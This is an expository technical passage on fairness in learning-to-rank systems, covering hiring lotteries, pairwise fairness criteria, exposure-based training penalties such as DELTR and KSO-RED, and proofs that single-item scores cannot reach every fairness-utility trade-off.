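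The two arguments for lotteries lead to different policies. Suppose an employer knows for certain that one applicant's merit is 0.8 and another's is 0.2. Singh and colleagues would always choose the first, because their lottery reflects only uncertainty. If claims are proportional to merit, the weighted lottery still gives the second applicant a 20% chance. An employer could reasonably reply that a much weaker applicant has no claim to the job. It is harder to say that a patient who needs a kidney has no claim to one.

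Jain and colleagues also argue that an applicant may face the same decision at many employers, even if each employer makes it only once. They report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring software vendor, so one system's mistake could lead many employers to reject the same person. Suppose 20 employers each choose ten people from the same 100 applicants. If they all pick from the top of the same ranking, the same 90 people are rejected everywhere. If each employer holds a separate, unweighted lottery, each applicant has a 12% chance of being rejected everywhere. A weighted lottery would fall between these extremes. Lotteries provide this benefit only if employers draw separately, and they do little for someone who applies for only one job.

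Critics of Broome's theory object that nobody can measure the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating scarce places has this problem, including sorting by predicted performance. Under their lottery, a person whose claim the employer underestimates still has some chance of being chosen, although the lottery does not remove the errors in measuring claims.

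## Putting the dependence into the training objective

Lotteries start from scores or probabilities that a platform already has. The platform can also intervene earlier, by training the model with a loss that compares applicants in the same list, so that each applicant's effect on the loss depends on the others. With single-item scoring, these comparisons affect only the model's parameters, and the trained model still scores each new applicant separately.

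### One list and three kinds of loss

A *pointwise* loss measures how far each item's score is from its own label. A *pairwise* loss penalises pairs of items ranked in the wrong order, and a *whole-list* loss depends on the complete ranking. The table compares these losses for three applicants whose true relevance is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Predicted scores | Total squared error (pointwise) | Pairs in the wrong order (pairwise) | DCG lost (whole list) |
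|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.12 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 0.64, 0.66, 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 of 3 | 0.11 |
| 0.80, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.05 | 1 of 3 | 0.04 |

The scores in the top row are the only ones that give the right order, but they have the highest squared error because they are all too low. Counting misordered pairs corrects this, but the count is the same whether the top two applicants are swapped or the bottom two. Swapping the top two lowers DCG nearly three times as much, because position weights fall fastest at the top.

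A model cannot learn directly from the last two columns, because most small changes in the scores leave the order unchanged, while a few abruptly swap two people. Pairwise and whole-list methods therefore train on smooth approximations.

### Fairness over pairs

Two applicants can only be in one of two orders, so ordering a pair is a binary classification problem. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, use this to adapt the classifier criteria. For groups $G$ and $H$, they define *pairwise accuracy* as

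$$A_{G>H}=\Pr\big(f(x)>f(x') \mid y>y',\ x\in G,\ x'\in H\big),$$

where $f$ is the score, $y$ is the label, and both people come from the same pool. It is the share of pairs in which the ranker correctly puts a more relevant member of $G$ above a less relevant member of $H$.

*Cross-group* fairness requires $A_{A>B}=A_{B>A}$. If the groups are women and men, the ranker must put a better-qualified woman above a man as reliably as it puts a better-qualified man above a woman. *Within-group* fairness requires the ranker to be equally accurate for pairs of women and pairs of men. One reason to keep the two requirements separate is that labels can be less reliable across groups. On a video site, for example, sports experts may rate sports videos and cooking experts may rate cooking shows, so few ratings help compare a sports video with a cooking show. If no labels are trustworthy, an alternative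 is *pairwise statistical parity*, which ignores labels and requires each group to come first in half of all mixed pairs.

Measuring accuracy over pairs restores additivity, because each accuracy is an average over a set of pairs that the labels and groups determine before training starts. Engineers can therefore use the constrained training methods developed for fair classifiers. The results for different pairs are still not independent. Three applicants form three pairs, which would allow eight combinations of results if the pairs were independent. Two of these are circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse, which leaves six possible orders.

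*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses similar definitions for a recommender system, counting an item as better if the user clicked on it. To avoid rewarding clickbait, the paper compares accuracy only among items that held users' interest equally well after the click.

Beutel and colleagues also show that rankings with the same overall accuracy can treat groups differently. Suppose a list contains three items from each group and the user clicks on the fourth item. That item is above two of the other five, so pairwise accuracy is 40%. If the order is AABABB, the clicked item is from group A. It is below both other items from its own group but above two of the three from group B. If the order is AAABBB, the clicked item is from group B and is below every item from group A. Beutel and colleagues consider the second order worse,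 because the system puts group A first even when the user wants something from group B.

### Cross-group errors in calibrated scores

A common measure for scores with yes-or-no labels is the *AUC*, the probability that a random positive person scores above a random negative one. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define a version that takes the two people from different groups:

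$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=\Pr(R_1^a>R_0^b).$$

$R_1^a$ is the score of a random positive member of group $a$, and $R_0^b$ is the score of a random negative member of group $b$.

Kallus and Zhou's main example comes from the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. After the news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias, its maker replied partly by pointing out that the AUC was the same for black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on data about 6,167 defendants, with higher scores for people less likely to reoffend. The AUC was slightly higher among black defendants (0.74) than among white ones (0.70), but comparisons between the races favoured white defendants. A black defendant who did not reoffend scored above a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure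 was 81%. An algorithm designed for ranking gave almost the same gap, so the cause was not simply that the first model was a classifier.

The scores were also well calibrated within each group. In the first classification example, the platform gave scores of 0.8 and 0.2 to both groups. Counting ties as half, a qualified member of either group scores above an unqualified member of the other 80% of the time. Recalibrating group B's scores to 0.57 and 0.08 raises this rate to 96% for qualified members of group A and lowers it to 64% for qualified members of group B. Calibration and equal treatment of the truly qualified therefore conflict in rankings too. Beutel and colleagues prove this with an extreme case, in which everyone's score is their group's average. These scores are calibrated, but everyone in one group ranks above everyone in the other.

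Even an accurate and calibrated model may produce an xAUC gap when groups differ in their share of positives, so the gap alone does not show that the model is badly made.

### Reducing the gap during training

Beutel and colleagues tested a pairwise penalty on a large production recommender at Google. The ranker was a neural network trained with a pointwise loss to predict clicks and later engagement. The sensitive subgroup made up about 0.2% of all items. To measure users' preferences separately from the effect of position, they ran an experiment on a small share of requests. The system picked two relevant items at random, put them in second and third place in random order, and recorded any click.

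They used half of these pairs to train the model and half to evaluate it. The new training objective added a penalty equal to the size of the correlation between the clicked item's group and how far its score exceeded the other item's. This correlation was measured over pairs with one item from each group. If the model is better at recognising clicked items from one group, the correlation is not zero and the loss rises.

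The table shows how much higher pairwise accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup.

| Pairs compared | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The penalty nearly closed the cross-group gap, partly by lowering accuracy for items outside the subgroup. It also made the system rank subgroup items first more often than users' clicks alone would justify. Most live experiments showed no change in overall engagement, although a change affecting 0.2% of items might be hard to detect. The results cover one unnamed subgroup and one model picked at random from several test versions.

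A penalty like this gives engineers no direct control over the remaining gap. Narasimhan and colleagues instead maximise overall pairwise accuracy while requiring the gap to be at most 0.01 on the training data. They compared the two approaches on five ranking tasks. Each cell below shows the overall pairwise accuracy on test data, with the fairness gap in brackets.

| Task | Groups | No fairness term | Penalty of Beutel and colleagues | Constraint |
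|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated searches | Two artificial groups | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Finding businesses | Chains and others | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.00) |
| Finding toxic comments | With and without the word "gay" | 0.97 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.96 (0.01) |
| Finding experts | Women and men | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.54 (0.10) |
| Finding high-crime communities | Share of black residents | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.04) |

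The loss of accuracy ranges from nothing to 12 percentage points. In the search for experts, the ordinary model used gender as a strong sign of expertise and often ranked women above men. Correcting this slightly improved accuracy on new topics, probably because it reduced overfitting. However, a limit set in training may not hold on new data. In the same task, the training limit was 0.01, but the gap on test data was 0.10.

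### Equal pairwise accuracy does not give equal exposure

Pairwise accuracy counts each correctly ordered pair equally, wherever the items appear in the list. Beutel and colleagues prove that if overall pairwise accuracy is equal for two groups, their clicked items have the same average position. They present this as a link to fairness of position, but an equal average position does not guarantee equal exposure.

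Suppose each of many jobs has five applicants, exactly one of whom is suitable. Of the four unsuitable applicants, two are from group A and two are from group B. When the suitable applicant is from group A, the platform ranks them first half the time and third the other half, below one unsuitable applicant from each group. When the suitable applicant is from group B, the platform always ranks them second, below an unsuitable applicant who is equally likely to be from either group.

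All four pairwise accuracies are 75%, and the suitable applicant's average position is second in both cases. But the usual position weights give that applicant an average exposure of 0.75 in group A and 0.63 in group B. Moving from second place to first gains 0.37, while dropping from second to third loses 0.13, so the group with more varied positions gets more exposure. If recruiters contact only the first person on the list, suitable applicants from group A have a 50% chance of being contacted and those from group B have none.

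### A penalty computed on the whole list

An early method for training on exposure was DELTR, which Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, built on an existing ranker called ListNet. ListNet avoids working with every possible order by considering only who comes first. It converts the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ in a list into *top-one probabilities*,

$$P_s(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}},$$

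and does the same with the labels. The loss measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_y(i)\,\log P_s(i).$$

Here $P_y$ comes from the labels and $P_s$ from the predicted scores. Raising one person's score lowers everyone else's top-one probability, so the loss is no longer a sum of separate terms. For the three sets of scores in the earlier table, the loss is 1.069, 1.079 and 1.076, which ranks them in the same order as their losses in DCG.

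DELTR adds a penalty for unequal exposure, with exposure defined as the top-one probability multiplied by the weight of first place:

$$L_{\text{DELTR}}=L+\gamma\,\max(0,\;E_0-E_1)^2.$$

$E_1$ is the protected group's average exposure, $E_0$ is the other group's, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the protected group already gets more exposure than the other group. *FairSearch* (2019), which describes software containing DELTR, notes that the method then behaves like an ordinary ranker.

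Zehlike and colleagues tested DELTR on a search for experts among 1,092 people who had written to a web standards organisation's mailing lists. They biased the training lists by ranking men above women among both experts and non-experts. A standard ranker given people's gender put all the women at the bottom. Withholding gender worked best, because the artificial bias was unrelated to the other features. DELTR with a strong penalty came close to that result.

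In a second test, the task was to rank engineering students by predicted first-year grades. Women had lower average grades, so bringing their exposure close to men's made the ranking less accurate. DELTR reduced accuracy less than reordering the finished list with FA\*IR did.

Zehlike and colleagues also give a legal reason for addressing fairness during training. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion test because white candidates did much better than black ones. The court said that employers may consider a test's racial impact while designing it. Zehlike and colleagues argue that adding a fairness term in training resembles designing the test, whereas reordering a finished list resembles rejecting its results. This is only an analogy, because the court was not considering ranking software.

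A technical weakness of DELTR is that its exposure measure, top-one probability, may have little to do with people's actual positions. If the model's scores are the relevance values of the six software engineers in the exposure example, the women's top-one probabilities are on average 3% lower than the men's. But DELTR sorts people by score, which gives the women 45% less exposure under the usual position weights. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the order, yet it increases the gap in top-one probability to 95%. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by making its scores more similar, without changing anyone's position.

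### Training a lottery

Top-one probabilities would match people's real chances of coming first if the platform drew rankings at random instead of sorting. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train such a lottery. They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which each remaining person's chance of getting the next position is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is that person's score. The probability of a complete ranking $r$ is

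$$\pi(r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{r(i)}}}{e^{s_{r(i)}}+\dots+e^{s_{r(n)}}},$$

where $r(i)$ is the person in position $i$. Suppose the values of $e^s$ for three applicants are 3, 2 and 1. The most likely order has probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 × 1 = 1/15. Doubling every score changes the values to 9, 4 and 1 and raises the most likely order's probability to 51%. The scores therefore control both the order and how random it is.

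Training maximises the average NDCG minus $\lambda$ times a measure of unfairness, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of fairness. For two groups, the measure is

$$D=\max\left(0,\;\frac{E_A}{U_A}-\frac{E_B}{U_B}\right),$$

where $A$ is the group with the higher average relevance $U$, and $E$ is average exposure. This is a one-sided version of the disparate treatment criterion. It prevents the stronger group from getting more than its proportional share, but lets the weaker group get more than its share. That avoids the cases in which exact proportionality is impossible.

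Ten applicants can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so computing these averages exactly is impractical. Singh and Joachims use *policy gradient*, a technique from reinforcement learning:

1. Score every applicant in a training pool.
2. Draw several rankings from the lottery.
3. Calculate each ranking's usefulness and its effect on fairness.
4. Adjust the model to make the better rankings more likely and the worse ones less likely.

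The technique works because the gradient of an average over rankings is itself an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(r)\,\nabla\log\pi(r)\big].$$

$\Delta(r)$ is the value of a ranking, such as its NDCG. Only the lottery's probabilities have to change smoothly with the model's parameters, so $\Delta(r)$ itself does not need to be smooth. Engineers can therefore train on real position weights instead of a substitute such as top-one probability.

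Without a fairness term, the method was competitive with rankers of the time. On a public web search dataset from Yahoo, a small neural network scored an NDCG of 0.771 on the top ten results, compared with 0.759 for a standard linear ranker and 0.790 for a method based on decision trees.

A simulation tested whether the method could detect a biased feature. It used 100 pools of ten items, with about two items in each pool from a minority group. An item's relevance was the sum of two features, capped at 5, but the data recorded the second feature as zero for everyone in the minority. A model trained for usefulness alone used both features about equally, which underrated the minority. As the weight on fairness increased, the model relied more on the first feature. Singh and Joachims also tried estimating relevance first, then finding a fair lottery for the estimates. That made the rankings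 less fair as the fairness weight rose, because the method treated the minority's low estimates as correct. DELTR's penalty had little effect on the disparity.

The success depended on correct relevance labels during training, which were available because the simulation biased only a feature. A follow-up, *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019), extends the approach to biased and noisy user feedback. Another, *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021), greatly reduces the computation needed to estimate the gradients.

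### Fairness on queries the model has not seen

The expert search showed that a ranker can be fair on its training data and much less fair on new topics. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, prove a limit on this drop in fairness. They treat each query-item pair as a classification problem, in which the system decides whether to return the item for the query. Equal opportunity then requires relevant items from both groups to have the same chance of being returned, averaged over all queries. Training adds the gap between the two groups' chances to the ordinary loss.

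Standard results about generalisation assume independent examples, but the items for one query are related. A search engine may have chosen them together or removed duplicates. Konstantinov and Lampert assume only that the queries are independent. If each of $N$ queries has $m$ items, they can divide the data into $m$ sets, each with one item from every query, so that the items within a set are independent. A known inequality for partly dependent data then gives a bound in which the $Nm$ items count as only about $N$ independent examples.

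With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap on future queries is at most the gap on the training data plus

$$8\sqrt{\frac{2\left(v\ln\frac{2eNm}{v}+\ln\frac{48}{\delta}\right)}{N P^2}}.$$

Here $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is, and $P$ is the share of the data in the rarest combination of group and relevance. The extra term shrinks as the number of queries grows, but not as the number of items per query grows.

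The theorem shows that fairness can generalise, but its guarantee is too weak for an audit. Suppose $v$ is 10, each query has ten items, the rarest combination makes up 10% of the data, and the desired confidence is 95%. With a million queries, the extra term is 1.44, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. With 100 million queries, it is 0.16. Actual performance may be much better than this worst case.

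The theorem also covers only systems that decide on each item separately, for example by returning everything above a fixed threshold. It does not cover systems that fill a fixed number of places, or people's positions in the list. In effect, it extends a guarantee to ranking by again assuming that each decision depends only on the item's own features and that any combination of decisions is possible.

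The experiments used short lists of one to five results. On 652 academic searches, with papers grouped by their authors' seniority, the new method reduced unfairness by 27% on average without significantly lowering ranking quality. On about a million web questions, with passages grouped by internet domain, it reduced unfairness by 24%. DELTR reduced unfairness by 14% on the academic searches, but its software could not handle the larger dataset. FA\*IR made no overall difference to unfairness on the academic searches and increased it on the web questions. The comparison favours the new method because the older ones were designed for different definitions of fairness.

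Enforcing fairness separately for every query hardly helped on either dataset. Academic search queries had only 3.4 relevant papers each on average, so the gap between groups on a single query was probably mostly due to chance. Averaging over queries gives a more stable target, but it allows unfairness on one query to cancel out unfairness on another.

### Concentrating on the top of the list

DELTR averages exposure over the whole list, although an employer may interview only the first few people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, train a ranker to balance exposure among the top $K$ items. Their penalty for each list is

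$$\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}\psi(s_i-\lambda)\,e_i-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}\psi(s_i-\lambda)\,e_i\right]^2.$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the group sizes, $e_i$ is an item's top-one probability, and $\lambda$ is now the score of the item in position $K+1$. The function $\psi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so an item counts almost fully if its score is well above $\lambda$ and hardly at all if it is well below. Unlike DELTR's penalty, this one is the same whichever group is ahead.

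The difficulty is that $\lambda$ changes whenever the model changes, and sorting every list again at each step would be slow. Zhang and colleagues find $\lambda$ by minimising

$$(K+\varepsilon)\lambda+\sum_i\max(0,\,s_i-\lambda),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. Raising $\lambda$ a little increases the first part by $K+\varepsilon$ for each unit and reduces the second part by the number of items still above $\lambda$. The total therefore falls while at least $K+1$ items are above $\lambda$ and rises once only $K$ are left, so the minimum is exactly at the score in position $K+1$. Their algorithm, KSO-RED, uses a smoothed version of this problem. It updates a running estimate of $\lambda$ for each list from small samples of items while it trains the model.

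The algorithm provably approaches a point where small changes to the model no longer improve the combined objective. This does not guarantee a fair ranking. The objective also rewards relevance, so a considerable gap may remain at that point.

The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, with films grouped as horror or not, documentary or not, or from before or after 1990. Zhang and colleagues report that their methods generally gave more relevant rankings than earlier methods did at the same level of fairness. The table shows one set of results with a strong fairness penalty. SO-RED is their version that balances exposure over the whole list. Each cell gives the NDCG, with the exposure gap in the top $K$ in brackets.

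| Method | $K=50$ | $K=100$ | $K=200$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fairness penalty | 0.577 (0.0139) | 0.591 (0.0069) | 0.597 (0.0034) |
| DELTR | 0.545 (0.0114) | 0.566 (0.0042) | 0.559 (0.0008) |
| SO-RED | 0.574 (0.0103) | 0.589 (0.0063) | 0.595 (0.0012) |
| KSO-RED | 0.572 (0.0095) | 0.585 (0.0042) | 0.590 (0.0012) |

At $K=50$, KSO-RED cut the gap by 32% while lowering NDCG by less than 1%. SO-RED cut it by 26% with a slightly smaller loss of NDCG. At $K=200$, the two had the same gap and SO-RED gave the more relevant ranking, so focusing on the top helped only when the top was a small part of the list. Even $K=50$ was about a sixth of each 305-film test list, so the experiments do not show how well the method works for a shortlist of five or ten people. The method also measures exposure by top-one probability, so the gap still depends on the scale of the scores as well as on people's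 positions.

### The finished score still ignores the actual rivals

ListNet, DELTR, Singh and Joachims's lottery and KSO-RED all train on lists, but each computes an item's score from only that item and the query, not the other items in the list.

Suppose a woman with a relevance of 0.70 and a man with a relevance of 0.72 both apply for two jobs with identical descriptions. For the first job, the strongest applicants are all men, so ranking the woman above this man would narrow the gap in exposure between the groups. For the second, the strongest applicants are all women, and the same change would widen it. A method that scores each applicant separately and sorts by score must put the same person ahead both times.

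A Plackett-Luce lottery has the same limitation. The woman finishes above the man with probability $e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_m})$, where $s_w$ and $s_m$ are their scores. This probability does not depend on who else applies. Training can find the value that works best on average over past pools, but it cannot set a higher one for the first job and a lower one for the second. Singh and colleagues study the resulting losses in *Scoring Is Not Enough*.

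## Why one score per item cannot reach every trade-off

A score computed from each applicant alone fixes the order of any two applicants, whoever else applies. This doesn't limit a platform that only wants the most useful ranking, but it can limit one that also wants a small gap between groups.

### Why sorting maximises usefulness

Take any ranking in which a less relevant applicant is above a more relevant one. Call their relevances $r'$ and $r$, with $r>r'$, and the weights of the higher and lower positions $w$ and $w'$. Swapping the two applicants raises the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) by

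$$(r-r')(w-w').$$

If an applicant with relevance 0.6 is second and one with 0.8 is fourth, swapping them raises the DCG by 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, the difference in relevance times the difference in position weight. This gain doesn't depend on anyone else's relevance, so the platform can keep swapping out-of-order pairs until the list is sorted by relevance. Every swap raises the DCG, so no other order does better. A lottery over orders can't do better either, because its expected DCG is an average of the DCGs of those orders.

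The argument works for any weights that fall from top to bottom, so the platform doesn't need to know how steeply attention falls. The resulting rule is to sort by the probability of relevance, which *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* calls the *probability ranking principle*. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. According to Robertson, its main problem is that it treats each document independently of the rest. When two news articles cover the same story, for example, the usefulness of the ranking is not a sum of separate terms for each article. With group fairness, usefulness can still be such a sum, but the fairness part of the objective causes the difficulty.

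### Why a gap between groups does not split

In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues measure the unfairness of one list by

$$V=\left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A}w_i r_i-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i\in B}w_i r_i\right|,$$

where $r_i$ is person $i$'s relevance, $w_i$ is the weight of the position that person holds, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people from each group in the pool. Under the earlier assumption about clicks, this is the difference between the groups' expected clicks per member. If the pool contains only one group, $V$ is zero by convention. The platform wants to maximise

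$$T=\alpha\,\text{DCG}-(1-\alpha)V,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only fairness matters) to 1 (only usefulness matters).

Suppose group A is ahead. The bars around the difference then have no effect, and $T$ becomes a sum with one term per person:

$$T=\sum_{i\in A}\left(\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n_A}\right)w_i r_i+\sum_{i\in B}\left(\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{n_B}\right)w_i r_i.$$

Multiplying each person's relevance by the factor in brackets gives an adjusted value that depends on the size of the person's group in the pool. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a member of group A with relevance 0.7 gets an adjusted value of 0.175 in a pool with two members of the group and 0.28 in a pool with five. The plus and minus signs also depend on which group is ahead, and the platform learns that only after ranking everyone. If it assumes group A is ahead and sorts by the adjusted values, group B may end up ahead, which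 would make the signs wrong.

### What counts as a good enough score

Singh and colleagues call a pair of measures, one for usefulness and one for unfairness, *scorable* at a given $\alpha$ if, for every set of possible items and every distribution that generates the pools, some single-item score produces rankings with the highest possible average $T$.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. Engineers may choose the score knowing which kinds of pool to expect, but they must choose it before they see the particular pool, as they do with trained rankers. If they could choose a new score for each pool, the definition would be trivial, because they could find the best order first and then assign scores to match it.

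The definition otherwise assumes ideal conditions. The score can use each person's true relevance and group, so there are no estimation errors, and the engineers know the distribution exactly. If a trade-off is still out of reach, more data or a larger model cannot fix that.

A good order in one pool cannot make up for a bad order in another, even though the definition concerns an average. The best possible rule treats each pool separately, so the benchmark is already the average of the best results for each pool. A score that gives a worse order than necessary in any pool that can occur will fall short of that benchmark.

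### Three applicants of equal relevance

The smallest clear example has three applicants, all with relevance 1, and the usual position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.50. Every order has the same DCG, 2.13, so only the gap matters. If the applicants come from both groups, one of them is the lone member of their group, and the gap depends on where that person is:

| Position of the lone member | Gap |
|---|---:|
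| First | 0.435 |
| Second | 0.119 |
| Third | 0.315 |

For example, if the lone member is first, its group's average exposure is 1 and the other group's is 0.565. The best order puts the lone member in the middle.

A deterministic single-item score cannot produce that order. Members of the same group are identical here, so they get the same score, and one whole group always comes first. If group A comes first, the gap is 0.435 when group A has one member and 0.315 when it has two. Scoring group B higher swaps the two gaps.

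Now suppose each applicant is equally likely to come from either group. A quarter of all lists contain only one group and have no gap. In three eighths of them, group A has one member, and in another three eighths it has two. The average gaps are as follows:

| Rule | Average gap |
|---|---:|
| Same group always first (single-item score) | 0.281 |
| Larger group first | 0.237 |
| Random order | 0.217 |
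| Lone member in the middle | 0.089 |

The second and fourth rules are simple, but both require the platform to count the groups before it places anyone. Single-item scoring misses the best trade-off by $0.192(1-\alpha)$.

### The theorem for deterministic scores

The first theorem generalises this example to longer lists. Suppose $m$ people have equal relevance and $p$ of them belong to the group that comes first. The gap is then the average of the top $p$ weights minus the average of the rest:

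$$\phi(p)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}w_i-\frac{1}{m-p}\sum_{i=p+1}^{m}w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of position $i$. With three people, $\phi(1)$ is 0.435 and $\phi(2)$ is 0.315. If $\phi(p)$ is greater than $\phi(m-p)$ for some $p$, then for any deterministic score there is a pool where reversing the ranked list would narrow the gap without changing the DCG. This is because, whichever group the score puts first, some pools will contain exactly $p$ members of that group.

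Singh and colleagues prove that such a $p$ exists whenever $w_i+w_{m-i+1}$ is not the same for every $i$. The example meets this condition because the first and last weights add up to 1.50, while twice the middle weight is 1.26. When the condition holds, for every $\alpha$ below 1, there are items and a distribution of pools for which no deterministic single-item score reaches the best average.

The condition rules out weights that fall in equal steps, as in one of the paper's examples, where inspectors visit sites in order and each place further down the list adds the same delay. Scoring can also fail with such weights. With weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.50, both scores in the three-person example give a gap of 0.375, so reversing the list does not reduce the gap. Putting the lone member in the middle reduces it to zero. The condition is needed for the proof because the proof uses only reversed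 lists.

When relevance varies, one score per item can fail to reach every trade-off even in lists of two. Suppose group A has two members, with relevance 0.9 and 0.5, and group B has one, with relevance 0.7. A pool can contain any two of the three.

- For A's 0.9 and B's 0.7, putting B first reduces the gap from 0.46 to 0.13 and costs 0.07 of DCG.
- For B's 0.7 and A's 0.5, putting A first reduces the gap from 0.38 to 0.06 and also costs 0.07.
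- For the two members of group A, there is no gap, so the more relevant one should be first.

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and about 0.81, the best orders put B's 0.7 above A's 0.9, A's 0.9 above A's 0.5, and A's 0.5 above B's 0.7. These orders form a cycle, so giving each item a single score cannot produce all three.

### Random scores help, but not enough

A platform can also draw each person's score separately at random, as the Plackett-Luce model in effect does. If all three applicants' scores come from the same distribution, every order is equally likely and the average gap is 0.217. That is smaller than the gap from any deterministic score, and no other way of drawing the scores separately gives a smaller one in this example. It is still more than twice the smallest possible gap, 0.089.

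The second theorem extends the negative result to every randomised single-item score, under the same condition on the weights. Because each person's score is drawn separately, there is always some chance that everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. Consider a pool in which this outcome has the larger of the two gaps, $\phi(p)$. A lottery that swaps the order of the groups whenever this outcome occurs, and otherwise copies the original, has a strictly smaller average gap, so the original lottery was not the best. Separate draws cannot produce the improved lottery because it depends on the whole pool.

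Singh and colleagues also trained a Plackett-Luce model on 50,000 simulated lists. Each list had eight items, drawn with repetition from five types whose relevance ran from 1 to 5 and whose groups alternated. The model's results were almost the same as those of the best deterministic scores, and both were clearly worse than the best order found by checking every permutation. Random scores reduced the loss in the three-person example but made no visible difference in this larger one.

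### How large the loss is

Singh and colleagues prove that, for nine equally relevant people from two equally likely groups, every deterministic score falls short by at least $0.05(1-\alpha)$. They write the position weights as both $1/(\log_2 i+1)$ and $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which give second place a weight of 0.50 and 0.63 respectively. The 0.05 bound matches the second formula, and the first would give 0.06.

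This bound greatly understates the loss because it compares scoring only with the rule that puts the larger group first. In the three-person example, that comparison would account for 0.045 of the full 0.192. The best order for nine people usually mixes the groups, and in a simulation the loss was about 0.30. The paper reports this figure for $\alpha=1$, but it must be for $\alpha=0$, since the loss is proportional to $1-\alpha$ and so is zero at $\alpha=1$. The average gap under single-item scoring is also about 0.30 with these weights, so the best orders remove nearly all of that gap.

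The loss also depends on how similar the groups are in relevance. In the three-person example, suppose members of group A have relevance 1 and members of group B have 0.9. A deterministic score then falls short for every $\alpha$ below about 0.93. Above that, usefulness matters so much that group A should always come first, and a score can produce that order. If group B's relevance is 0.5, a score falls short only when $\alpha$ is between 0.67 and 0.71. For lower values, group B should always come first, because its members need more exposure to get as many clicks. The loss therefore occurs over the widest range of $\alpha$ when the groups are nearly equal in relevance, which is also when a large gap in exposure is hardest to justify.

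### Which fairness measures the result covers

The measure $V$ compares clicks per person without adjusting for merit, so a ranking can sometimes score better on it by putting the less relevant group first. Someone who rejects equal clicks per person as a goal might instead divide each group's clicks by its total relevance, or compare exposure alone. Singh and colleagues mention both variants and expect similar losses. The three-person example supports this expectation, because all three measures give the same gaps when everyone's relevance is 1.

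This conclusion doesn't extend to fairness defined as a property of the scores. For example, a platform might require that nobody can predict a person's group from their score. A single-item score may satisfy this requirement, but the requirement doesn't constrain how many clicks each group gets.

### Averaging first changes the problem

So far, each list's gap has counted in full, even if the next list favours the other group. In their work on training a lottery, Singh and Joachims instead average each person's exposure over all the rankings the lottery might produce for one pool, and then measure the gap. With three equally relevant applicants, a random order gives everyone an expected exposure of 0.71, so this gap is zero in every pool and random single-item scores are already optimal. When relevance varies, different pools may still need different lotteries.

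The result also depends on whether one compares the groups' exposures by difference or by ratio. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) gives an example with two items from different groups in random order. The difference averages zero, but the ratio averages 1.11 because it is 0.63 in one order and 1.58 in the other.

A platform can also average across pools, so that a list favouring group A offsets one favouring group B. This might suit a film service that wants each category to reach a wide audience. Singh and colleagues tested this averaging with their five item types, comparing all 120 deterministic scores with a linear program that could choose a different order for each pool. The table shows some of their results.

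| $\alpha$ | DCG: best score | DCG: linear program | Gap: best score | Gap: linear program | $T$: best score | $T$: linear program |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 11.75 | 13.21 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 13.27 | 13.21 | 0.33 | 0 | 6.47 | 6.61 |
| 0.8 | 13.36 | 13.21 | 0.45 | 0 | 10.60 | 10.57 |
| 0.9 | 13.36 | 13.21 | 0.45 | 0 | 11.98 | 11.89 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, the linear program's advantage is only about 2%. The difference is larger at zero gap, where a deterministic score has to give up 12% of the highest possible DCG and the linear program gives up 1%. The last two rows contain an error. The linear program could have chosen the same orders as the best score, so its $T$ should never be lower.

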